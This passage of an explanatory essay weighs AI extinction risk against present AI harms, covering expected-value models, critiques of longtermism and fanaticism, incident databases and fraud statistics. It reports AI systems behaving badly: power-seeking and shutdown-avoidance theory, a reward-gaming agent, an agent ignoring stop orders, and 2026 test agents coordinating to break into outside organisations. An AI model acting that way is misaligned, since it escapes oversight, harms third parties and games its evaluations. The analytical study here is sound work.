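Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion than Bostrom. They consider AI that can do all valuable work better than people, and break the chance of disaster into four probabilities: that such AI arrives ($p_1$), that it takes over the main decisions ($p_2$), that its goals conflict with human welfare ($p_3$), and that initially good goals go wrong later and nobody can correct them ($p_4$). The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

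$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \left[1 - (1-p_3)(1-p_4)\right]$$

The part in square brackets is the chance that the AI's goals are harmful from the start or become so later. If all four probabilities are 50%, the result is 19%. Setting the first to 20% and each of the others to 10% gives the superforecasters' 0.38%, but Growiec and Prettner chose those numbers themselves to match the total.

Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction from AI, and might refuse to develop the technology at all if some risk remained. The planner accepts large gambles only if extra consumption can raise well-being without limit. The same holds in Jones's model unless AI also lengthens lives. Growiec and Prettner's planner adds up discounted well-being over an unlimited future, which extinction would cut short, so the calculation isn't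 limited to people alive today. Their analysis hardly covers disasters that humanity survives, because it focuses on AI takeovers and leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse.

Clancy's study of biotechnology shows how much can depend on that choice. He estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But faster science could also let terrorists engineer new viruses sooner. If civilisation is safe, the benefits outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15% of people a year, or 12 million of the eight billion alive today. Clancy argues that the tournament's forecasts imply far fewer deaths.

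Deaths from survivable epidemics therefore don't change his verdict on science, but the end of civilisation might. In one version of his model, which uses the specialists' forecasts, slowing science is better only if the future is worth more than 100 years of present-day welfare. People alive today have only about 40 years left on average, so someone who counts only them would still favour faster science, unless she expected their lives to become much better or longer. Someone who also counts the next few generations could accept the same forecasts and want to slow science down.

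## What are the objections to letting a small chance of extinction decide?

Counting even a few centuries of future births makes extinction about nine-tenths of the expected harm from AI, whether the chance of extinction is the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3%. Some critics dispute the numbers in this calculation, and others think expected value is the wrong way to decide.

### The future may be short

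Extinction this century would cost humanity only the centuries it would otherwise have had, and there may not be many. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues on this basis that reducing existential risk matters less if the risk is high. Suppose that every century carries the same risk $s$ of extinction. The expected number of further centuries is then

$$(1-s) + (1-s)^2 + (1-s)^3 + \dots = \frac{1-s}{s}$$

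At a risk of 20% a century, humanity can expect four more centuries. At 0.1%, it can expect 999.

Now suppose that people remove a fraction $f$ of this century's risk and leave later risks unchanged. Surviving this century secures it and, on average, $(1-s)/s$ more, which comes to $1/s$ centuries. The chance of surviving rises by $fs$, so the gain in centuries is

$$fs \times \frac{1}{s} = f$$

Halving this century's extinction risk is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, and removing it completely is worth just one century. If the risk is 20% per century, even cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

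The gains from reducing the risk are larger if later centuries are better than this one, but they are still large only if the risk is low. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and almost 50,000 times as much when it is 0.2%.

If humanity's future would be short anyway, extinction is a much smaller loss, but its share of expected harm falls less sharply. The table shows that share, calculated by applying the earlier formula to the 2022 medians and assuming ten billion births a century.

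| Risk per century | Expected further centuries | Future lives lost | AI experts: extinction's share | Superforecasters: extinction's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 40 billion | 87% | 82% |
| 5% | 19 | 190 billion | 96% | 95% |
| 1% | 99 | 990 billion | 99% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 10 trillion | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Raising the risk from 0.1% to 20% makes the loss from extinction about 200 times smaller, but extinction still accounts for more than four-fifths of the expected harm. The superforecasters also have little reason to expect a short future, because their median forecast for extinction from all causes by 2100 was about 1%, and a constant risk of 1% a century would leave about 99 more centuries.

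Longtermists usually reply that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation goes through a "time of perils" between inventing technology that could destroy it and learning to manage the danger. Thorstad accepts that this could make reducing risk enormously valuable, provided the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. The gain falls to 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to 0.1 if it lasts 50. Thorstad compares this to facing a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only this weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. But someone who faces the same daily risk all year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the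 time they have.

He doubts that the risk will fall far enough. People may become wiser and more cooperative, but he finds no detailed account of how this would make the risk many times smaller. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but probably not from an AI system that had already taken control of the Earth. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the time of perils by managing the other dangers. If it could, the time-of-perils reply would be especially strong for AI risk, because surviving the arrival of AI might make later centuries safe.

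Uncertainty about the risk also weakens the argument. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly sure either way about whether humans will survive for a billion years. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk is 20% in every century but gives a 10% chance to its being 0.1%. The expected number of further centuries is

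$$0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 999 \approx 104$$

Nearly all of the expected future comes from the less likely possibility, so a constant-risk model implies a short expected future only if someone is almost certain that the risk will stay high.

### Influence may fade or be unknowable

A long future matters to a decision only if people can predictably affect it. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The alternative is work to prevent existential catastrophes, for which he counts only benefits more than 1,000 years from now.

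He deliberately makes assumptions that disfavour the long-term option. He supposes that if all of humanity spent the next thousand years working only on survival, the chance of surviving that period would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance of survival by $2 \times 10^{-14}$, or one in 50 trillion. The benefit can also disappear later, because another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money helped to save, or because a new civilisation might have arisen anyway if humanity had died out.

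If humanity eventually settles other stars, the long-term option is better as long as such events happen less often than once every 7,400 years or so. If people never leave the solar system, the limit is about once every 83 million years, which is very demanding. But the second limit depends heavily on the pessimistic assumptions. If $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion improvement and the solar system one day supports 100 times as much value as it does now, an event every 170 years or so would be rare enough.

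Tarsney also considers uncertainty about these assumptions. If there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that these events happen at most once in a million years, the long-term option is still about 47 times as good as the health programmes. He concludes that the challenge is serious but "not fatal to the longtermist thesis". But he is uneasy about relying on such unlikely assumptions, because the long-term option's advantage may depend on a combination of them with a joint probability of $10^{-18}$ or less.

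The fading of effects over time does little to reduce extinction's share of expected harm, because extinction is about as lasting as a change can be. Tarsney thinks reducing existential risk may have more lasting effects than reforming institutions, since people can undo a reform or achieve it later. For the same reason, the effects of a disaster that humanity recovers from would probably fade faster than those of extinction.

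The cluelessness argument raises a harder problem. The philosopher James Lenman pointed out in 2000 that almost any action affects which people exist centuries later, and nobody can foresee whether this will do more good or harm. Sometimes the unknown effects plausibly cancel out. Helping a stranger across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not helping. Greaves argued in 2016 that the difficult cases are those with reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a strict AI law might prevent a fatal accident, or it might give the lead to a country that takes less care.

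Suppose a regulator can say only that such a law might raise the risk of extinction by as much as 0.001 percentage points or lower it by as much as 0.002. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, the expected effect is somewhere between a billion lives lost and two billion saved. She can't tell from expected value whether to support the law, and counting more future lives widens the range.

She could look for measures with fewer plausible drawbacks, such as monitoring waste water for new diseases. She could also point out that a health programme's effects over the next thousand years are just as hard to foresee, so cluelessness doesn't favour the health programme. In any case, cluelessness is about the effects of actions, so someone with no idea whether a law would help can still believe that most of the expected harm from AI comes from the chance of extinction.

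### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Philosophers use the term fanaticism for letting a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh a certain, modest one. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, describes a choice between saving one life for certain and funding speculative research into computers that run on positronium, an exotic form of matter. The donation to research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Under expected value theory, funding the research is better however small that chance is, even though the person the money could have saved dies.

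This conclusion is surprisingly hard to avoid. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal because it multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by only a thousandth. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for $10^{50,000}$ years with less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working, and they die that night.

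Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of such choices has an unpleasant consequence. On a "reckless" theory, the final ticket is better than the guaranteed year. On a "timid" theory, people may refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Fanaticism is the view that even a tiny chance of a good enough outcome can be better than a certain modest benefit. The most natural way to reject it is to say that there is a limit to how much value there can be. But if the limit applies to the whole history of the world, the value of another happy life depends on how close the world already is to the limit, and therefore on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson counts this dependence on remote events among the problems with rejecting fanaticism, and he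 finds fanaticism more plausible.

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero. This would explain why nobody should give their wallet to a stranger who promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. But the rule is hard to apply consistently, because a 1-in-1,000 risk might consist of a million separate possibilities, each with a one-in-a-billion chance. Someone who ignored each of them would ignore the whole risk. Petra Kosonen argues that longtermism still holds even if people ignore small probabilities, according to an online *Summary* of her work.

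Neither 0.38% nor 3% is small enough for this objection to apply. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested disregarding chances below 1 in 10,000, roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day. The superforecasters' figure for extinction, 0.38%, is 38 times as high. It is also nearly four times the average American's risk of dying in a car accident over a decade, a risk that people wear seat belts to reduce. Counting a few centuries of future births is enough to give extinction a large share of expected harm, so that result doesn't depend on vast stakes either.

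The objection has more force for a single donor than for a government, because a donor may care about the chance that her own money makes the difference. On Tarsney's pessimistic assumptions, $1 million has a 1-in-50-trillion chance of doing so. But many small contributions can together be a reasonable bet. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, so each million dollars has about a 1-in-400-million chance of preventing one. A government that ignored every chance that small would never fund the package, even though the whole package has a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

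### When expected loss is infinite

Expected value can also fail if harm has no upper limit. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, derived a result that he called the dismal theorem. In outline, it works like this:

1. Nobody has enough data on extreme outcomes to know how widely they range, so the probability of ever larger losses falls slowly.
2. Consumption could fall by half, then by half again, and so on without limit.
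3. In a standard model with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, each halving does twice as much harm as the one before.
4. Harm then grows faster than its probability shrinks, so the expected loss is infinite.

Suppose the chance of $k$ halvings is proportional to $1/k^2$. An outcome with 20 halvings is a quarter as likely as one with ten, but about a thousand times as bad. A society that took the result literally would give up nearly everything to reduce such a danger slightly.

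William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The probability of a disaster has to fall slowly enough as its severity increases, and harm has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. If harm grew like that, people would give up almost anything to avoid even a minute chance of catastrophe. But people cross busy roads, and governments spend only modest sums on watching for asteroids.

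Measuring harm in lives keeps the expected loss finite, as long as the number of possible future lives is finite. The expected loss then depends heavily on that number, but extinction's share of it depends less. If the loss from extinction is capped at 80 billion lives, ten times the present population, extinction still accounts for 92% of expected harm under the experts' forecasts and 88% under the superforecasters'.

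### The arguments for the probability may be weak

The probabilities themselves may rest on poor arguments. Carlsmith's six-step argument relies on the claim that AI systems with many different goals would seek power and disempower humanity in the process. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) thinks the argument requires a much stronger claim than its defenders have established. Even if power is useful to AI systems and they seek some of it, the argument works only if many kinds of system would seek so much that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

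Developers might give a system the wrong goals by accident. In one experiment, an AI agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad objects that many such examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand a good deal about what people want. He told GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since a system that gives the right answer in conversation may act differently during a long task.

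In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the argument that agents tend to seek power. Their theorem shows that if you shuffle the rewards an agent would get in different situations, the agent does better in most arrangements by keeping its options open, and being switched off closes nearly all of them. For example, if the agent could end up in ten situations and one of them is being switched off, that one has the highest reward in only a tenth of the arrangements.

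Thorstad replies that resisting shutdown is far from taking over the world. He also suggests that developers could use the same counting to their advantage by replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless ones, which he calls Dreamland. An agent there could only do things like count sheep, yet most arrangements of rewards would favour going in. If a clever agent would see through this trick, then counting states is not a good way to predict its behaviour. We also can't learn much about a particular agent by shuffling rewards. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and it isn't just luck that he doesn't prefer the opposite. He expects that AI systems able to learn human values, even imperfectly, would also be unlikely to end up with reversed ones.

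People who find the evidence stronger have answers to some of this. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the theorem to agents that learn their goals through training, and found that under simplifying assumptions these agents would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Carlsmith's argument requires only that some misaligned systems seek power on a large scale. If companies use thousands of different systems, a small fraction of them might be enough. A system with the goal of disempowering people would have a reason to hide that goal, so good behaviour in conversation provides only limited reassurance.

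Thorstad's criticisms are a good reason to put less weight on the power-seeking argument, but they don't show that the risk is negligible. A lower probability of extinction would greatly change how expected harm divides. For each group's forecasts, there is a number of future lives at which extinction accounts for 90% of expected harm. With that number held fixed, if the true chance of extinction is a tenth of the forecast and the chance of a survivable catastrophe stays the same, extinction's share falls to 47%.

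### Which objections lower extinction's share

Some critics of fanaticism would ignore tiny probabilities, which means rejecting expected value as the measure of harm, at least in extreme cases. The dismal theorem is another reason to reject it if harm has no upper limit. The objections about fading influence and cluelessness leave extinction's share of expected harm largely unchanged, but they are reasons to doubt how much anyone can do about it.

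Three of the objections lower extinction's share of the expected harm. They are that the future may be short, that value may have a limit, and that the estimated probability of extinction may be too high. The first two lower the share only modestly unless the future is very short or the limit very low. Someone who thinks humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, and that forecasts of AI extinction are ten times too high, would put extinction's share at 40% using the experts' figures and 31% using the superforecasters'. Survivable disasters would then account for most of the expected harm, even counting future people. But these two beliefs are awkward to combine, because nearly all of this century's 20% risk would have to come from something other than AI.

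## Do the harms AI causes today outweigh the risk of catastrophe?

Many people who dislike the talk of extinction object that AI is already hurting people, and they want governments to deal with that first. If only deaths count, today's harms look far smaller than the expected deaths from a catastrophe by 2030, even at the low probability superforecasters give it. But the records of present harm are poor, most of the harm isn't fatal, and money isn't always best spent on the problem with the larger expected harm.

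### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The annual total stayed below 100 until 2022. Human editors check each submission, which improves the records but delays them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs an automated monitor that searches news in many languages and finds far more incidents. It logged a peak of 435 in January 2026, when its six-month average reached 326 a month.

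The rise in recorded incidents doesn't show that AI has become more dangerous at the same rate. The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports (Booth, 2026, in TIME), so it tends to grow when journalists write more about AI. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Stanford HAI says the database favours English-language media and highly visible cases.

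One editor's research can also affect which incidents the database includes. Between May and July 2026 the database added 148 entries, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (*AI Incident Roundup*, 2026) explains that fake videos around the country's election prompted him to search the local news and work backwards. He warns readers not to treat the number of entries in any group as a measure of how often that kind of harm happens.

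| Kind of harm | New entries | A reported or alleged case |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | A cloned voice of a woman's daughter in a fake kidnapping call |
| Political influence | 25 | Fake street interviews before Kosovo's election |
| Errors in legal and other records | 19 | Court filings that cite nonexistent cases |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | A robotaxi in the way of an ambulance after a mass shooting |
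| Sexual images | 12 | Students' fake pornographic images of classmates |
| Privacy and reputation | 12 | A fake image that misled people searching for an escaped wolf |
| Chatbots and self-harm or violence | 11 | A chatbot company's failure to intervene before a user's suicide |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | An agent that tried to delete a user's emails despite orders to stop |
| Public authority and automated decisions | 8 | An arrest after a false facial-recognition match |
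| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | AI-assisted layoffs that fell heavily on people on protected leave |

Each entry counts once, however much harm it involves. The escaped wolf counts the same as Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, and a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part.

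Atherton gives no total for deaths. His list includes suicides, a fatal car crash in Texas, and killings by people who had reportedly consulted ChatGPT, but most of these cases are still allegations. Calculating a total would first require deciding which of the deaths AI caused.

### Harm that AI causes and harm it accompanies

AI's contribution to a harm is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without AI, and the latter is often guesswork. In February 2023, Google's Android alert system reportedly underestimated the Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey, which killed tens of thousands of people, and failed to send urgent warnings to millions. The failure may have caused many deaths compared with a world in which the system worked, but probably very few compared with a world that had no such system. A count of deaths caused by AI could therefore change by thousands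 depending on which comparison its compiler uses for this one case.

The figures for fraud are better. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that the FBI's annual survey of internet crime for 2025 was the first to include a section on AI. The table shows how much of their losses victims linked to AI.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses connected with AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cyber-enabled crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
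| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fake business emails | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |

The AI losses came from 22,364 complaints, about 2% of those the FBI received. Their average loss was around $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

The 4.3% could be too low or too high. It includes only cases in which the victim noticed AI and mentioned it, so it misses voice clones good enough to go unnoticed. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks the losses could be understated. But investment fraud gangs were stealing billions before they had chatbots. If they would have stolen half of the $893 million without AI, AI caused only half of the losses.

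The 2026 expert panel's forecasts handle this better because they compare two scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion in losses in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion difference, about a third of the higher figure, is the experts' estimate of what faster AI progress would add. It is only a forecast, and because AI exists in both scenarios, it doesn't measure AI's total effect. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) says AI's net effect on cybercrime could even be beneficial, presumably because AI also helps defenders, and calls for better data to settle the question.

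Harm from wrongful decisions is also hard to attribute. When police arrest the wrong person after a false facial-recognition match, the arrest might not have happened if the software hadn't picked out that face or if officers hadn't relied on the match. It makes sense to attribute the arrest fully to each, but then the shares add up to more than 100%, and the same arrest can be counted once as AI harm and again as police misconduct.

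The figures for jobs are the least certain. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) cites an estimate that AI puts more than 300 million jobs at risk, but jobs at risk may not be lost. Counts of layoffs attributed to AI may also be too high, because a company that cuts staff for ordinary reasons may prefer to blame AI. Incident databases hardly help, because a slow fall in hiring produces no incident to report.

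### The break-ins of 2026

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. An investigation published in August by the research group METR found that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Insider.gr reports that other developers disclosed similar incidents soon after OpenAI did. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

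The break-ins caused no reported deaths, so they add nothing to a count of present deaths. They matter more as evidence about larger risks. El Louadi's table of AI risks, from November 2025, lists the current impact of misaligned superintelligence as "None observed". That is still true of superintelligence, but it is now much harder to argue that AI systems acting together against their developers' intentions is only a hypothesis. However, the agents don't seem to have been seeking power. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring worked.

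### The case for putting present harms first

Someone who proposes to reduce fraud or wrongful arrests can point to the victims and check a year later whether there are fewer. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way, which is part of why Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to rely on them.

Many of the victims also have little power. Girls whose classmates make fake nude images of them can't do much about it alone. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, adults aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, compared with $4.6 billion for people in their thirties and forties. Some scammers are victims themselves, because gangs in Southeast Asia force trafficked people to do the work.

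A death count also gives no weight to a wrongful arrest or a fake pornographic image, though each is a wrong done to a particular person. A man jailed because software falsely matched him to a suspect has a claim on the state, and that claim doesn't weaken because everyone else faces a small risk of death. No calculation of expected deaths can answer this argument. But the argument supports rules against such arrests and compensation for their victims, and a government that provides both still has to decide what to do about catastrophe.

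El Louadi goes further and argues that talk of existential risk does harm. He separates observable risks, such as job losses, bias and concentrated power, from speculative ones. When the two are confused, he argues, governments spend effort on controlling systems that don't exist, the dominant companies escape antitrust and privacy rules by presenting themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, and the public accepts present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. He quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who says that public conversation drifts to science fiction while three or four companies gain unprecedented economic and computing power. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has also long argued that the people AI already harms deserve attention.

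The point about companies is serious, but a claim can suit a company and still be true. Dismissing catastrophic risk would also suit a company that wanted no safety rules. The appeal to observation is weaker. An irreversible disaster can't appear in the record before it happens, so its absence is little evidence of whether it will. El Louadi's own table also rates concentrated power as hard to do anything about, so a problem can be observable and still be hard to solve.

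### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers stated their hypotheses in advance.

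Each group of participants read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table shows how the existential-threat headlines changed the ratings.

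| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two effects in the first row and the 0.18 below them are statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests. So the headlines made existential harm seem more plausible, and in the first study they made immediate harm seem more plausible too. The one sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42, narrowly missed significance and didn't reappear in the larger third study.

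In that third study, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. Perhaps they gave high ratings to anything serious, since a ten-point scale can't show how much worse the end of humanity would be than a biased hiring tool.

This is good evidence about one part of the distraction claim, but *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, goes too far in treating the claim as refuted. The essay is about worries, whereas El Louadi is mainly concerned with policy and funding. A minister with time for one bill has to choose between two problems even if voters can worry about both. The participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to sign a petition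 and to say which policies they supported, but the main article doesn't report those results.

People campaigning to prevent human extinction from AI may gain more than they lose by talking about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, while warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long. They work in advocacy and communications, so they have a professional stake in the question.

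### The case against putting present harms first

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Price (2024) replies in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

In Price's view, the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse. A hospital emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. If AI might kill everyone, Price argues, those who want to set the danger aside need an extremely strong case, and *Nature* offered nothing close to one.

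He suggests commercial aviation as a crude standard, at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. The superforecasters' 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 10,000 times as high. (A flight lasts hours and the forecast covers more than four years, so the comparison is very loose.)

Price shows that nobody should dismiss the risk, but how people should respond to it is a separate question. An emergency room can act on a small chance of serious illness because its first response is a cheap test. A ban on some kinds of AI would be more like a criminal punishment imposed on people who had done nothing wrong. A small chance of catastrophe justifies monitoring AI systems closely, but harsher measures need better evidence. Price doesn't want to neglect present harms either. He thinks that choosing between the two kinds of risk is a needless handicap.

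### The break-even

The 2026 panel's medians for an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 were 0.1% for superforecasters and 0.3% for experts. Such an event would kill at least 800 million people, so expected deaths are at least

$$0.1\% \times 800 \text{ million} = 0.8 \text{ million} \qquad 0.3\% \times 800 \text{ million} = 2.4 \text{ million}$$

The deadline is about four and a half years after the survey, so the expected deaths come to roughly 180,000 to 530,000 a year. The 362 incidents recorded in 2025 would match the lower figure only if they had killed an average of about 500 people each. At the OECD monitor's rate of about 3,900 incidents a year, the average would have to be about 45. Most of the cases in Atherton's list killed nobody.

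Since there is no reliable count of present deaths, the next table tries several. If AI now kills $M$ people a year, the two harms are equal when the chance of catastrophe by 2030 is

$$p = \frac{4.5 \times M}{800 \text{ million}}$$

| Deaths AI causes now, per year | Break-even chance of catastrophe | Superforecasters' 0.1% is higher by a factor of | Experts' 0.3% is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
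| 100 | 1 in 1.8 million | 1,800 | 5,300 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 180,000 | 180 | 530 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 18 | 53 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,800 | 1.8 | 5.3 |

If AI kills 1,000 people a year, the superforecasters' estimate would have to be 180 times too high before present deaths outweighed the risk of catastrophe. Under slow AI progress, the panel's forecast is 0.08%, which hardly changes the result. Even the 2022 superforecasters' 0.01% would mean about 18,000 expected deaths a year.

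However, an error by a factor of 180 is possible. If asking for odds instead of percentages affected superforecasters even a thousandth as much as it affected the public, their estimate of 180,000 deaths a year would fall to about 300, and nobody could say which harm was larger. Prioritizing catastrophe on the basis of deaths therefore requires believing that careful forecasters can tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 200,000.

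### Putting a price on the rest

Most present harm isn't fatal, and leaving it out favours the view that the risk of catastrophe is greater. The FBI's figures cover crimes reported in the United States, so the fairest comparison is within that country. The superforecasters' forecast implies that an average American has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030. At $10 million per life, avoiding that risk is worth $1,000 per person. For 340 million people, that comes to $340 billion, or about $76 billion a year over the period. The experts' forecast gives about $230 billion a year.

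The $893 million that victims linked to AI is just over 1% of the superforecasters' $76 billion. If AI had caused all of the $20.9 billion, the share would be more than a quarter. That would put present harm much closer to the risk of catastrophe than the death counts did, and fraud is only one kind of harm. If AI also cost 1.1 million American workers $50,000 a year each, the total would reach $76 billion. Matching the experts' figure would take about four million such workers.

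Job losses on that scale could therefore reverse the result for anyone who trusts the superforecasters and counts only people alive today. But the calculation leaves out some of today's harms, such as wrongful arrests and fake sexual images, as well as everything survivors of a catastrophe would lose. Counting future people would make the case for preventing extinction much stronger.

### Where effort does the most good

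The next dollar should go where it prevents the most harm, which may not be where the total harm is largest. In 2025 an FBI operation contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency fraud, 78% of whom didn't know they were being defrauded. It prevented an estimated $226 million in losses, or about $60,000 per person contacted, which must be far more than contacting them cost. By contrast, nobody has measured how much any amount of spending lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe.

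Suppose AI now kills 1,000 people a year and a government can afford only one of three equally expensive programmes. The first would halve those deaths. The second would lower the chance of catastrophe by a thousandth of its present value. The third would achieve 60% of each reduction. The table shows the expected lives saved each year.

| Programme | Using the superforecasters' 0.1% | Using the experts' 0.3% |
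|---|---|---|
| Present harms only | 500 | 500 |
| Catastrophe only | 178 | 533 |
| Both, at 60% | 407 | 620 |

Catastrophe accounts for more than 99% of expected deaths in both columns. But if the superforecasters are right, the best programme is the one that does nothing to prevent it, because present deaths are much easier to prevent in this example. The combined programme is best on the experts' forecast. It is also slightly better for someone who gives the two forecasts equal weight, saving an average of 513 lives, compared with 500 for the first programme and 356 for the second.

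Some measures help against both kinds of harm. Isolating AI agents better during tests would have protected Hugging Face in July, and developers would need the same precaution for a far more dangerous system. The European Union's code of practice for AI requires companies to assess whether their models could enable large-scale cyberattacks. *Global Cybercrime Damages* points out that this requirement could cover thousands of small attacks as well as one enormous one, whereas companies' own safety policies usually consider only single large events.

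Like Kasirzadeh, Bales (2025) describes in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* how present harms could combine into a catastrophe. If they can, reducing present harms would help prevent that catastrophe, though it would do less against a sudden takeover by a system that escaped from a laboratory. Many other useful measures reduce only present harms or only the risk of catastrophe. Teaching people to recognise a cloned voice won't stop an agent from breaking out of a test, and limits on the largest AI models won't stop police from arresting someone after a false match.
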